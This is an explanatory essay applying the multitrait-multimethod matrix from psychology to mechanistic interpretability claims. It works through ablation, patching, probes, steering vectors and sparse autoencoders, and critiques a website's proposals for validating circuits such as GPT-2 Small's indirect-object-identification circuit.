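# Applying the multitrait-multimethod matrix to mechanistic interpretability claims

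## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and the tools it would be applied to

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that psychologists use to find out whether a test measures the characteristic it is named for or mostly reflects the method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske introduced the design in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). A researcher measures several characteristics, each by several methods, and compares all the resulting correlations.

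Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Its researchers report that a particular group of components carries out a task, or that a particular pattern of activity represents a concept. Each finding depends on the tool used, and a different tool might have produced a different finding. The matrix might help separate the network's influence on a finding from the tool's, although few interpretability studies have used it.

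In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a trait is what a researcher wants to measure, and a method is the procedure that produces the score. For example, honesty is a trait that can be measured by two methods, a questionnaire and a rating by classmates. In a neural network, the trait would be a mechanism, a concept or a disposition, and the method would be an interpretability tool.

### Two reasons for a correlation

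A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In psychology the scores belong to people. If pupils who score high on one honesty test also score high on another, the two tests correlate. This may be because both measure honesty, but Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a shared procedure can also produce the correlation. They called every test a "trait-method unit", since people respond to the format of the questions as well as to their content. Some people tick "agree" whatever the statement, for example, and some prefer the extreme ends of a scale.

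The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had run into this in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. He attributed this to a halo effect, the tendency of a good general impression to influence every specific judgement, because he thought the two qualities could not really be so closely related. His argument relied on common sense, which is a poor guide to how strongly two traits are related.

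Campbell and Fiske argued that a clear demonstration needs several traits and several methods at once. If two methods agree about honesty, a researcher who has measured no other trait cannot tell whether they would agree just as well about anything else. When one questionnaire yields a high correlation between honesty and courtesy, the researcher needs a second method to tell whether honest people are courteous or the questionnaire itself produced the correlation.

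*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* describes a method effect as unwanted variance caused by how a researcher collected the information. This definition assumes that the researcher could have measured the same attribute another way. For example, reports by an employee, a colleague and a supervisor on the employee's skill at resolving conflicts may all be flawed, but researchers hope the flaws differ. A construct that only one method can measure poses a deeper problem, because it may be impossible to separate from that method, as Fiske (1997) warned in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*. Fiske contrasted psychology with the measurement of temperature, for which physicists have about twenty methods, a theory for each, and close agreement among them.

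Agreement between methods also differs from reliability, which is how well a method agrees with itself when the researcher repeats the measurement. A reliable method can still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions on a single scale, with reliability being agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by procedures as similar as possible, and validity being agreement between attempts by procedures as different as possible.

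### The matrix and its four kinds of cell

Campbell and Fiske illustrated the design with invented numbers for three traits (A, B and C), each measured by three methods. That makes nine sets of scores and 36 correlations between them. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives the same numbers a more concrete setting: sixth-grade pupils, with self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control (how far people believe that they control what happens to them) as the traits, and a paper-and-pencil test, a teacher's rating and a parent's rating as the methods. With only the paper test (1) and the teacher's rating (2), the matrix looks like this:

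| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: self-esteem, paper test | (.89) | | | | | |
| B1: self-disclosure, paper test | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| C1: locus of control, paper test | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| A2: self-esteem, teacher | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| B2: self-disclosure, teacher | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| C2: locus of control, teacher | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

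The figures in parentheses are reliabilities (monotrait-monomethod values), which estimate how well each measurement repeats. Campbell and Fiske put them where an ordinary correlation matrix would have 1.00, since any set of scores correlates perfectly with itself.

The bold figures are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait (monotrait-heteromethod values). For example, pupils' self-esteem as measured on paper correlates .57 with their self-esteem as rated by their teacher. High values here are the evidence for convergent validity, meaning that independent methods agree about the same trait.

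The different-trait, same-method (heterotrait-monomethod) values are next to the reliabilities. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate .51 when the paper test measures both, and .68 when the teacher rates both. Such values can be high because the traits are related or because the shared method inflates the correlation.

The remaining values are correlations between different traits measured by different methods (heterotrait-heteromethod), such as the .22 between self-esteem measured on paper and self-disclosure rated by the teacher. Each pair of measures shares neither trait nor method, so these correlations serve as the baseline of the matrix. If they are well above zero, either the traits are related or the methods are less independent than they look.

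Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading the whole:

1. The same-trait, different-method values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to make further study worthwhile.
2. Each of them should exceed the different-trait, different-method values in its own row and column.
3. Each should also exceed the different-trait, same-method values for the measures involved, so that a variable goes together more with its own trait under another procedure than with other traits under its own procedure.
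4. The pattern of relations among the traits should look alike in every part of the matrix, whichever methods produced the scores.

The last three concern discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different traits can be told apart. A test can fail by correlating too little with other tests of its trait or too much with tests of other traits.

The invented matrix satisfies the first two criteria everywhere. Its .57 for self-esteem is well above the neighboring values of .22, .11 and .09. The matrix does less well when the correlations between methods are compared with those within a single method. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate .51 on the paper test, slightly below .57, but they correlate .68 in the teacher's ratings, which is more than either trait correlates with itself across the two methods. Locus of control correlates .46 between methods, less than its correlations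 of .59 and .58 with the other two traits in the teacher's ratings. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure typical of research on individual differences. The pattern of relations is consistent, since self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair in every part of the matrix.

Trochim compares reading such a matrix to a physician reading an x-ray: experience matters, and a violated rule need not settle the judgment. Campbell and Fiske also preferred inspection to a summary statistic. They wanted researchers to learn which methods to replace and which concepts to sharpen.

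### Splitting a correlation into trait and method

A simple model nevertheless makes it possible to put numbers on the two reasons for a correlation. Suppose that every score, after standardisation to a variance of 1, is a sum of three parts:

score = √t × trait + √m × method + error

Here t is the share of a score's variance from the trait and m is the share from the method. The model assumes that t and m are the same for every measure (equal loadings), that the methods are uncorrelated with each other and with the traits, and that the errors are random. The traits may correlate with each other, and r is that correlation. To find the correlation between two scores, one multiplies them term by term and averages over people. The products of unrelated parts average to zero.

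- For the same trait under different methods, only the trait parts match, so the correlation is t.
- For different traits under the same method, the trait parts contribute r × t and the shared method contributes m, so the correlation is (r × t) + m.
- For different traits under different methods, only the relation between the traits is left, so the correlation is r × t.

The self-esteem and self-disclosure figures give all three. The same-trait, different-method value is t, or .57. Subtracting the baseline of .22 from the same-method value of .51 gives m = .29. Dividing .22 by .57 gives a trait correlation of about .39. On this account, a bit more than half of the .51 correlation between the two paper tests comes from their shared method, and the rest comes from a real relation between the traits. A researcher who saw only the .51 would have overestimated how closely the traits are related.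 The model also implies that a measure's correlation with itself should be t + m = .86, which is near the .89 that Campbell and Fiske assigned to both paper scores.

The same subtraction works on averages from real data. Schmitt and Stults's *Methodology Review* describes a study in which five raters judged employees on four dimensions of performance, with each rater treated as a method. Correlations averaged .52 between ratings of different dimensions by the same rater, .42 between ratings of the same dimension by different raters, and .29 when both differed. The method component is therefore .52 − .29 = .23. The component specific to a dimension, beyond the general impression that all the ratings share, is only .42 − .29 = .13.

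This arithmetic rests on strong assumptions. Schmitt and Stults report that early critics found much the same assumptions hidden in the four criteria: that traits and methods do not correlate, that methods do not correlate with each other, and that a method affects all traits equally. The model fails even on the invented matrix once the teacher's ratings are included. Their method component would be .68 − .22 = .46, and adding .57 for the trait gives 1.03, more than the total variance of a score. *Scaling the Variance of a Latent Variable* reports that a standard statistical model fitted to the full matrix produced two negative error variances, which are also impossible.

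A naive reading of the matrix is most misleading when the methods are correlated. In the invented matrix, the second and third methods share some of their method variance, and the different-trait, different-method values between them run from .32 to .43, compared with .09 to .22 between the first and second methods. This overlap raises every correlation between the two methods, including the ones that count as convergent validity, so two methods with a common flaw will seem to confirm each other. The gap between the same-trait and different-trait values across the two methods is still informative, because the overlap raises both. Campbell and Fiske therefore thought that in practice a researcher could hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement on a trait beyond what the methods share.

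Method effects are also not always additive. *Browne's Composite Direct Product Model for MTMM Correlation Matrices* (Bechger, 2020) reports that Campbell and O'Connell found that sharing a method inflated the correlation between two traits more when the traits were already more closely related, as if the method multiplied the correlation. The values of t and m are best treated as first estimates.

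### What the design found in real data

Campbell and Fiske searched the published literature for matrices, and most of those they found were discouraging. One of the earliest came from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, which measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren using two methods, classmates' judgements and a word-association test.

Among the classmates' judgements, different traits correlated between .63 and .78. These correlations are close to the judgements' reliabilities (.74 to .89), so the children hardly distinguished a courteous classmate from an honest or hard-working one. Correlations between the two methods for the same trait were .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16 for school drive. Correlations between different traits measured by different methods averaged .10, so the two methods showed almost no agreement specific to any trait.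 Applying the subtraction to the classmates' judgements gives a method component of about .60.

The word-association test had reliabilities of only .28 to .42, and low reliability lowers correlations. But this cannot explain the whole result. Given their reliabilities, the two measures of courtesy could have correlated at up to about .48, but they correlated at .13. If Kelley and Krey had used only classmates' judgements, the high correlations among them might have been mistaken for evidence of a general good character.

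Burwen and Campbell's study of attitudes to authority shows how this happens. They measured people's attitudes towards their father, their boss and their peers, by interview and by a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interviews, attitudes to father and to boss correlated .64, as one would expect if people had a general attitude to authority. But the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −.10. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data held no evidence of a general attitude to authority, and remarked that the .64 on its own might have seemed to confirm one.

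"Social intelligence" failed in a different way. In data from the 1930s, Campbell and Fiske treated tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods for measuring it, with general mental alertness as the other trait. The three measures of social intelligence correlated .30, .23 and .31 with each other. Correlations between measures that shared neither trait nor method averaged .33. The social intelligence tests had no more in common with each other than with mental alertness tests that used different methods, so they did not measure a separate trait.

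The design can also produce favourable results. In the best data Campbell and Fiske could find, 124 first-year clinical psychology students were each rated on 22 traits by three sources: the students themselves, three teammates who had lived with them for six days, and a group of assessment staff. Assertiveness correlated .71 between staff and teammates, .48 between staff and self, and .46 between teammates and self. For 13 of the 22 traits, the same-trait correlations were clearly above the baseline in all three comparisons. However, the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so Campbell and Fiske gave most weight to the comparison of teammates with self, where agreement was lower.

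When two methods disagree, the matrix does not show why. Campbell and Fiske listed the possibilities: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing and people's behavior depends on the particular test. Convergence is easier to show than discrimination, and they accepted agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a minimum. For discrimination, a researcher can show that a measure of A overlaps little with measures of B and C, but A might still be indistinguishable from a trait that was not tested. They therefore advised including at least two traits that should be independent of each other, and methods that differ in where the data come from and how the researcher scores them.

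Accounts differ on how widely psychologists have used the design. Trochim writes that they have used it little, because measuring every trait by every method is expensive and because the result is a judgement rather than the single coefficient many researchers wanted. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call it widely used but acknowledge that experts still disagree about which of the later statistical models to fit to it.

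### What mechanistic interpretability claims

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability as the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for internal mechanisms and relates them to behaviour. It is needed because engineers design the training procedure but not the network it produces. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, but engineers do not learn from this process what the weights do.

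Most of the work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block (a small network) processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP block add their results to the vector at each position. At the end, the network turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. Activations are the numbers computed inside the network while it processes a particular text. A component is any part that a researcher can score or remove, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

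Early studies were largely manual, as Barez and colleagues recount. Researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019, many groups trained classifiers on activations to see what linguistic information a layer contained. Researchers later tried to describe networks as understandable features joined into circuits, which are small sets of components that each supposedly carry out one behaviour. By mid-2024, they could extract features automatically from models with billions of weights.

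Mechanistic interpretability claims now take a few standard forms: certain attention heads perform a task, a layer contains information about a property, a direction in the activations controls a behaviour, or a feature stands for a concept. Each pairs a trait with a procedure, as a psychological test does.

### The tools

*Ablation* means removing a component and measuring the effect on the network's output. Later layers use the component's output, so the experimenter has to put something in its place. Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero, mean ablation uses its average activity over many texts, and resample ablation uses its activity on another, randomly chosen text. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but the size of the collapse depends partly on the replacement, because a value that never occurs in normal operation can itself do damage.

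*Activation patching* transplants activity from one run of the network to another. The experimenter prepares two prompts that differ in one relevant respect, such as which of two names comes up twice, and runs the network on both. Then comes a third run on the second prompt, in which the experimenter overwrites one component's activity with the value saved from the first. If the output moves towards the answer for the first prompt, that component carries information about the difference. A common score is the fraction of the gap that the transplant closes:

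effect = (patched output − second output) ÷ (first output − second output)

A score of 0 means the transplant did nothing, and a score of 1 means this one component completely restored the first answer.

Patching takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has many components. *Attribution methods* estimate each component's effect on the output, often with much less compute. One such method, attribution patching, replaces the experiment with a linear approximation. It multiplies the difference between the two saved activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Direct logit attribution is simpler. It computes how much a head's addition to the running vector raises one token's logit, leaving out any influence the head has through later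 layers.

Attribution patching approximates the quantity that activation patching measures, so when the two rank the heads alike, their agreement is stronger evidence about the quality of the approximation than about the network. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. To test whether a layer represents the truth of a statement, a researcher collects the layer's activations for many true and false statements, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property from other features of the activations. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

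With a *steering vector*, the researcher changes the network's activations instead. A common recipe takes two sets of prompts, for example honest and dishonest ones, and subtracts the average activation on the dishonest set from the average on the honest set to get a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction while the network runs should make the output more honest, and the score is the change in behaviour. A large enough change in almost any direction will affect behaviour somehow, so a steering result needs comparisons with other directions and other behaviours. If a researcher builds a probe and a steering vector from the same prompts, both inherit the peculiarities of those prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even though probing reads activations and steering changes them.

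A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the activations and not from a concept of the researcher's choosing. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. It first computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds the original vector from those strengths. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the amount of feature activity:

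loss = (size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number λ sets how heavily activity counts, so a higher λ yields fewer active features and a cruder reconstruction.

SAE features have no labels at first, and there are thousands of them, too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and have it write a short label, such as "references to legal contracts". To test the label, they can have another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then compare the predictions with the feature's actual activity. A labelled feature thus depends on both SAE training and labelling, and either can introduce method variance. For example, a label based only on the passages with the strongest activity may miss what the feature does at moderate strength.

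### An example: the indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit claim is about how a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that it is performed by 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of a website that grades interpretability claims against criteria from several sciences, calls the IOI circuit the most thoroughly analysed in the field.

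Wang and colleagues described a three-step algorithm. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads (S for the repeated subject) then attend from the end of the sentence to the repeated name and suppress it. Finally, the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter disables the main ones.

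Most of the evidence came from ablation and patching, scored by the logit difference, which is how much higher the network's logit is for the right name than for the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the 26 heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Mechanistic Validity notes that this figure depends on the type of ablation, and cites later work by Miller and colleagues in which it fell below 50% under other types. Examining the weights of the name-mover heads without running any prompt gave some further support, because their structure is suited to copying names.

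The evidence meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria unevenly. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on activation patching both to find the circuit and to confirm it, so the strongest agreement is between closely related procedures. Their analysis of the weights is closer to an independent method, but it only partially supports the circuit. The original study provided little evidence of discriminant validity, because it did not test whether the same heads would score as highly on other grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. If they did, the 26 heads might process sentences in general, or patching might give them high scores whatever the task.

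## Proposals for building the matrix from neural network data

The fullest proposal for a multitrait-multimethod matrix of neural network findings comes from Mechanistic Validity, the website that grades the IOI circuit. A researcher chooses k circuits and m methods of finding them, applies every method to every circuit, and compares the k × m results in pairs. Lists of attribution scores are compared by correlation, and sets of components by the Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. The index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Three circuits and three methods give 36 comparisons: nine between results for the same circuit from different methods, nine between results for different circuits from the same method, and 18 between results that share neither circuit nor method.

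The site's example compares two methods for finding circuits on two tasks, IOI and greater-than. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a year later than 32. The first method, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies the linear approximation behind attribution patching to the connections between components. The second looks for heads whose weights have a suitable structure, without running the network on any text. According to the site, the two methods' IOI circuits must resemble each other more than EAP's IOI circuit resembles EAP's greater-than circuit. EAP's IOI circuit should in turn resemble EAP's greater-than circuit more than it resembles the weight-based greater-than circuit. If the first requirement fails, the site concludes that the circuit may be partly an artefact of the discovery procedure.

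### What the ordering demands

In terms of the simple model, where t is the trait's share of the variance, m is the method's share and r is the correlation between two traits, the site's ordering is:

t > (r × t) + m > r × t

The first inequality holds only if m is smaller than t × (1 − r), so the more closely two tasks are related, the less method variance is needed to violate it. If t is .60, the inequality holds for unrelated tasks at any method share below .60, but for tasks that correlate at .80 it fails once the method share reaches .12. A failure may therefore mean that the method is poor or merely that the tasks are similar.

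The second inequality holds only if m is greater than zero. Campbell and Fiske used the gap between the same-method values and the baseline as their sign of method variance. Tools with no method effects would produce no gap and so would fail the site's rule. The inequality makes more sense as a description of what usually happens than as a condition of validity.

The first inequality is Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, which they thought most research on individual differences failed. One of their examples is Anderson's 1937 study of drives in rats, which used an obstruction box and an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated .48, higher than any correlation between hunger in one apparatus and another drive in the other (.31 to .37), so they shared something specific to hunger. But hunger and thirst correlated .54 in the box and .87 on the wheel, where the two measures had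 reliabilities of .83 and .92. The hunger measures would fail under the site's ordering. Reading the cells separately shows that the measures work to some degree and that the wheel adds a lot of variance of its own.

Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, a specification dated 16 May 2026, confuses two versions of the test. Its wording calls for a comparison with different circuits measured by the same method, but its formula is:

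r(ia, ib) > r(ia, jb)

In the formula, i and j are circuits, and a and b are methods. The right-hand side compares circuit i under method a with circuit j under method b, so both circuit and method differ. A same-method comparison would need r(ia, ja). A researcher who programs the formula will therefore run a much easier test than the text describes. In Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix, the teacher's rating of self-esteem easily passes the formula, with .57 against at most .22 across the two methods, but fails the worded version, with .57 against .68.

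Mechanistic Validity's *F04 — Discriminant Validity* has another version, which divides the correlation between one method's scores for two tasks by the correlation between two methods' scores for one task, then subtracts the result from 1. A value above 0.5 counts as good discrimination. Even some of the best data in Campbell and Fiske's paper would fall short. Staff and teammate ratings of students' assertiveness correlated at .71, and the staff's ratings of assertiveness and cheerfulness correlated at .37, so the value is 1 − (.37 ÷ .71) = .48. The value also becomes unstable when the two methods hardly agree, because the divisor approaches zero.

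### The site's own evidence

The site's documents on the proposal name no author, and their figures for IOI conflict. *Construct Validity* lists an overlap of about 0.67 between the patching circuit and a weight-based one, and labels it a "project estimate". Mechanistic Validity gives the same number in a hypothetical example, where a weight-based method finds 20 of the 26 known heads and four others, so the two sets share 20 of the 30 heads in their union. In its assessment of IOI, Mechanistic Validity instead estimates 0.61, and adds that nobody has reported a systematic comparison.

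A third document, Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check*, reports about zero overlap between the weight-based circuit and the EAP circuit. It therefore classes both IOI and subject-verb agreement as underdetermined, meaning that the evidence does not settle which components belong to the circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* discusses this overlap only for subject-verb agreement.

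These numbers are hard to reconcile, because EAP approximates patching. If the weight-based set shared 20 heads with the patching circuit and none with the EAP set, the EAP set could include at most the circuit's other six heads. The site's protocol takes the top fifth of components by EAP score, which would be 29 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. The Jaccard index would then be at most 6 ÷ 49, or .12, so EAP and patching would disagree almost completely.

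The site also misreports other people's work. It credits Hewitt and Liang with a 2019 paper on structural probes that Hewitt wrote with Manning; Hewitt and Liang's paper of that year introduced control tasks for probes. It divides the 26 IOI heads into about 20 core heads and 6 backups, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), following Wang and colleagues, lists eight backup name movers. In one place it also gives 87% as the drop in performance after ablating the IOI circuit, but that figure is the share of performance the circuit keeps on its own, which is measured in a different experiment.

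The site's matrix for IOI and greater-than has six different cells, and only one is filled, with an estimate of 0.61. The site is useful as a study design, but it provides no evidence that the IOI circuit has convergent validity.

### Choosing traits and methods

Anyone who builds such a matrix must first decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske showed that the two can be swapped. In the social intelligence data, tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary had served as the methods. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same 15 correlations so that these three became the traits, and social and abstract content became the methods.

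| What the two tests share | Correlations | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | .30, .23, .31 (social); .38, .58, .48 (abstract) | Same trait, different method | Different trait, same method |
| Kind of task | .31 (memory), .48 (comprehension), .47 (vocabulary) | Different trait, same method | Same trait, different method |
| Neither | .33 on average | Baseline | Baseline |

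In the second arrangement, comprehension and vocabulary are above the baseline. Memory is not, and neither is social intelligence in the first arrangement. Campbell and Fiske considered comparisons with the baseline cells the most generally relevant because only those cells keep the same role in both arrangements. By that reasoning, the formula in *Construct Validity* is the safer of the two tests, even though it does not match its description.

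The right arrangement depends on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske noted that a tendency to agree with every statement is a nuisance to one tester but a trait to another who wants to measure acquiescence. Similarly, compensation by the backup name movers distorts ablation scores for someone who wants to know which heads perform IOI, but a researcher interested in redundancy would want to measure it.

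The traits should include some that are easy to confuse. Social poise, in Campbell and Fiske's example, is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but a test of it should also distinguish it from leadership. Mechanistic Validity similarly recommends comparing IOI with subject-verb agreement, since modular arithmetic would be too easy. It proposes a selectivity ratio based on faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's performance a circuit reproduces on its own:

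selectivity = (faithfulness on its own task − faithfulness on another task) ÷ faithfulness on its own task

If the IOI heads kept 87% of performance on IOI and, hypothetically, 58% on subject-verb agreement, their selectivity would be .33. According to the site, no published circuit paper reports this ratio. A low value would still be ambiguous, because both tasks involve tracking the subject of a sentence and may use some of the same heads.

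### What takes the place of people

Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* computes correlations over attention heads instead of people. Each method gives every head an importance score, and a rank correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the heads. The trait is a head's importance for a task, which varies across heads as honesty varies across people. High agreement would mean that the methods locate the task in the same heads, but they could still give different accounts of what those heads do.

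F03 defines its correlation over "circuit heads". If this leaves out the rest of the network, the heads will vary less in importance than a full sample would. Campbell and Fiske warned that such a restriction lowers correlations, and that restricting some traits more than others is a greater danger. Keeping only the IOI heads would restrict the traits unequally, because it removes the heads that are unimportant for IOI but keeps some that are unimportant for greater-than.

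Including all 144 heads creates a different problem, because most of them probably matter little to any one task. A rank correlation would then depend largely on the order of the unimportant heads, while an ordinary correlation would depend largely on a few heads with extreme scores.

Heads also affect each other's scores, whereas one pupil's honesty score does not normally change when another pupil leaves the room. Heads in later layers work on the output of earlier ones, and some, like the backup name movers, compensate for others. This makes the results less certain than the number of heads suggests. With 144 independent observations, correlations between unrelated scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about .08. If the dependence between heads leaves the equivalent of only 20 independent observations, the standard deviation rises to about .23, and a correlation of .30 becomes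 weak evidence that two scores are related. The heads also all come from one trained network, so generalising about language models requires more networks.

Whole models are a closer match to the people in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their criteria to correlations between rankings of models on different benchmarks. But an attention head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers would have to reduce a circuit finding to a single score per model. Models that share training data or an ancestor are also not independent.

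With prompts as the unit of analysis, a researcher can test whether two tools agree about when a mechanism is active, although prompts from one template are nearly copies of each other. SAE features work best as the unit when they all come from a single SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same network can produce different features, so the researcher must match the features before comparing them, and the matching procedure can add method variance.

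### Which methods are different enough

Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* sorts methods by the kind of signal they produce. The causal family measures changes after an intervention, the structural family examines weights, and the representational family looks for information in activations. Two others cover input-output behaviour and information flow, and a sixth checks the other measurements. The idea is that methods from different families fail for different reasons. Backup heads can make an important component look unimportant when it is ablated, but they cannot affect weight analysis. Weight analysis may pick out a structure that the network never uses, which ablation should reveal.

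The site's philosophy-of-science page applies this idea strictly. It warns that two gradient-based methods share an assumption of linearity, and that two methods which each keep a top percentage of components both assume that the relevant ones have extreme scores. Yet *Criterion C5* accepts any two rows from a list of tools, including the separate rows for EAP and activation patching, both classed as causal. The list also has a row for bootstrap stability, which measures how much a score changes across resampled prompts. Bootstrap stability does not select components, so its results cannot confirm or contradict another method's selection of components for a circuit.

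Methods from different families can still have much in common. In a 1954 study by Borgatta that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, popularity and expansiveness (a reputation for liking many people) correlated .47 when other participants supplied the data through two separate tasks. The correlation was .84 when the same observers rated both in one rating task. A probe and an ablation experiment that use the same prompts, or two interventions scored by the same logit difference, have a similar problem. A good matrix would vary the prompts and the scoring as well as the tool.

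Noise can also look like a method effect. If one method is unreliable, it will correlate weakly with every other method, while correlations within a reliable method stay high. The reliable method then appears to have more method variance than it does. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* sets a minimum reliability of 0.7 across two separate samples of prompts. Two methods with a reliability of 0.7 could correlate at no more than about 0.7, even if they measured the same trait.

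### How much overlap chance produces

A Jaccard index also needs a baseline, because two random sets will usually overlap. Suppose that two methods each select a share p of a network's components at random. The probability that both select a given component is p², and the probability that at least one does is 2p − p². The expected index is therefore approximately:

p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

Two random selections would score about 0.05 if each contained a tenth of the components, 0.11 for a fifth and 0.33 for a half. The convergence guide calls any value below 0.1 "near-zero", but random selections of the size it recommends for EAP would score slightly above 0.1. The site's other cut-offs are also inconsistent. *Construct Validity* counts 0.67 as strong agreement, while the convergence guide counts it as moderate.

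Sets of different sizes cannot reach an index of 1. If one method selects 10 heads and another selects 30, the index can be at most .33, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Some of the apparent disagreement would then come from where the researchers set their cut-offs. The site sensibly recommends reporting the index over a range of cut-offs.

F03 also offers Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In the hypothetical IOI example, the two methods select 20 heads in common and both reject 114, so they agree on 134 of 144 heads, or 93%. Random selections of the same sizes would agree on about 71%:

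kappa = (.93 − .71) ÷ (1 − .71) = .76

Correcting for random selection may not be enough. Both methods might favour the same quarter of the heads whatever the task, perhaps because those heads have large weights, and choose at random among them. If each method selects a tenth of all heads, it selects 40% of the favoured ones. The expected Jaccard index is then .4 ÷ 1.6 = .25, nearly five times the chance level, although neither method has detected anything about the task. Kappa would not reveal this, because it corrects only for the sizes of the sets. The shared preference would be visible in the different-trait, different-method cells, because it would also make one method's IOI circuit resemble the other method's greater-than circuit.

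### Factor models

Psychologists often fit a factor model to the matrix in place of the simple subtraction. It gives each measure its own loadings, which are numbers for how strongly the trait and the method affect it:

score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + error

A program searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the whole matrix. It often fails to converge, meaning that it finds no stable solution (this is unrelated to convergent validity), or it returns impossible values, such as the negative error variances for Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix.

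Small matrices contain too little information to fit the model. Two circuits and two methods give four measures, which have ten variances and covariances, but the model has 14 unknowns: four trait loadings, four method loadings, four error variances, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods. Three circuits and three methods give 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns. That should be enough, but the model can still fail when the loadings are similar.

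To see why, suppose that the loadings are equal and that the methods correlate with each other at s. The three kinds of correlation are then:

- Same trait, different methods: t + (m × s)
- Different traits, same method: (r × t) + m
- Different traits, different methods: (r × t) + (m × s)

The three equations have four unknowns. The ratings of employees in Schmitt and Stults's review averaged .42, .52 and .29 in these three cells. The trait share is .42 and the method share is .23 if the methods are uncorrelated, but the shares are .13 and .52 if the traits are uncorrelated. Both solutions reproduce the three figures exactly, as does a range of solutions between them, so the data do not determine whether the baseline of .29 comes from related traits or related methods.

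Campbell and Fiske had described the same difficulty in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor, about 21% from the form of the questions and about 11% from their content. The general factor might have reflected a real competence common to both subjects or the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared. Campbell and Fiske thought no one could interpret it without adding more distinct methods and more independent traits.

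One popular alternative drops the method factors and allows correlated errors between measures that use the same method. It usually yields a solution, but only by assuming that different methods are uncorrelated. In the employee example, this means choosing the largest possible trait share, .42. Interpretability tools often share prompts or scoring, so the assumption would tend to exaggerate their convergent validity. The usual fitting procedures also assume independent observations and roughly normal scores, and data from attention heads probably meet neither assumption. For a first matrix of circuits, inspecting all the cells is probably more informative than fitting a model.

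### The causal objection

A more basic objection is that the matrix consists of correlations, while researchers can intervene on networks. An experimenter can switch off an attention head and see what changes, which psychologists cannot do with a trait such as honesty. The claim that 26 heads perform IOI is causal, so an experiment seems a better test of it than a table of correlations.

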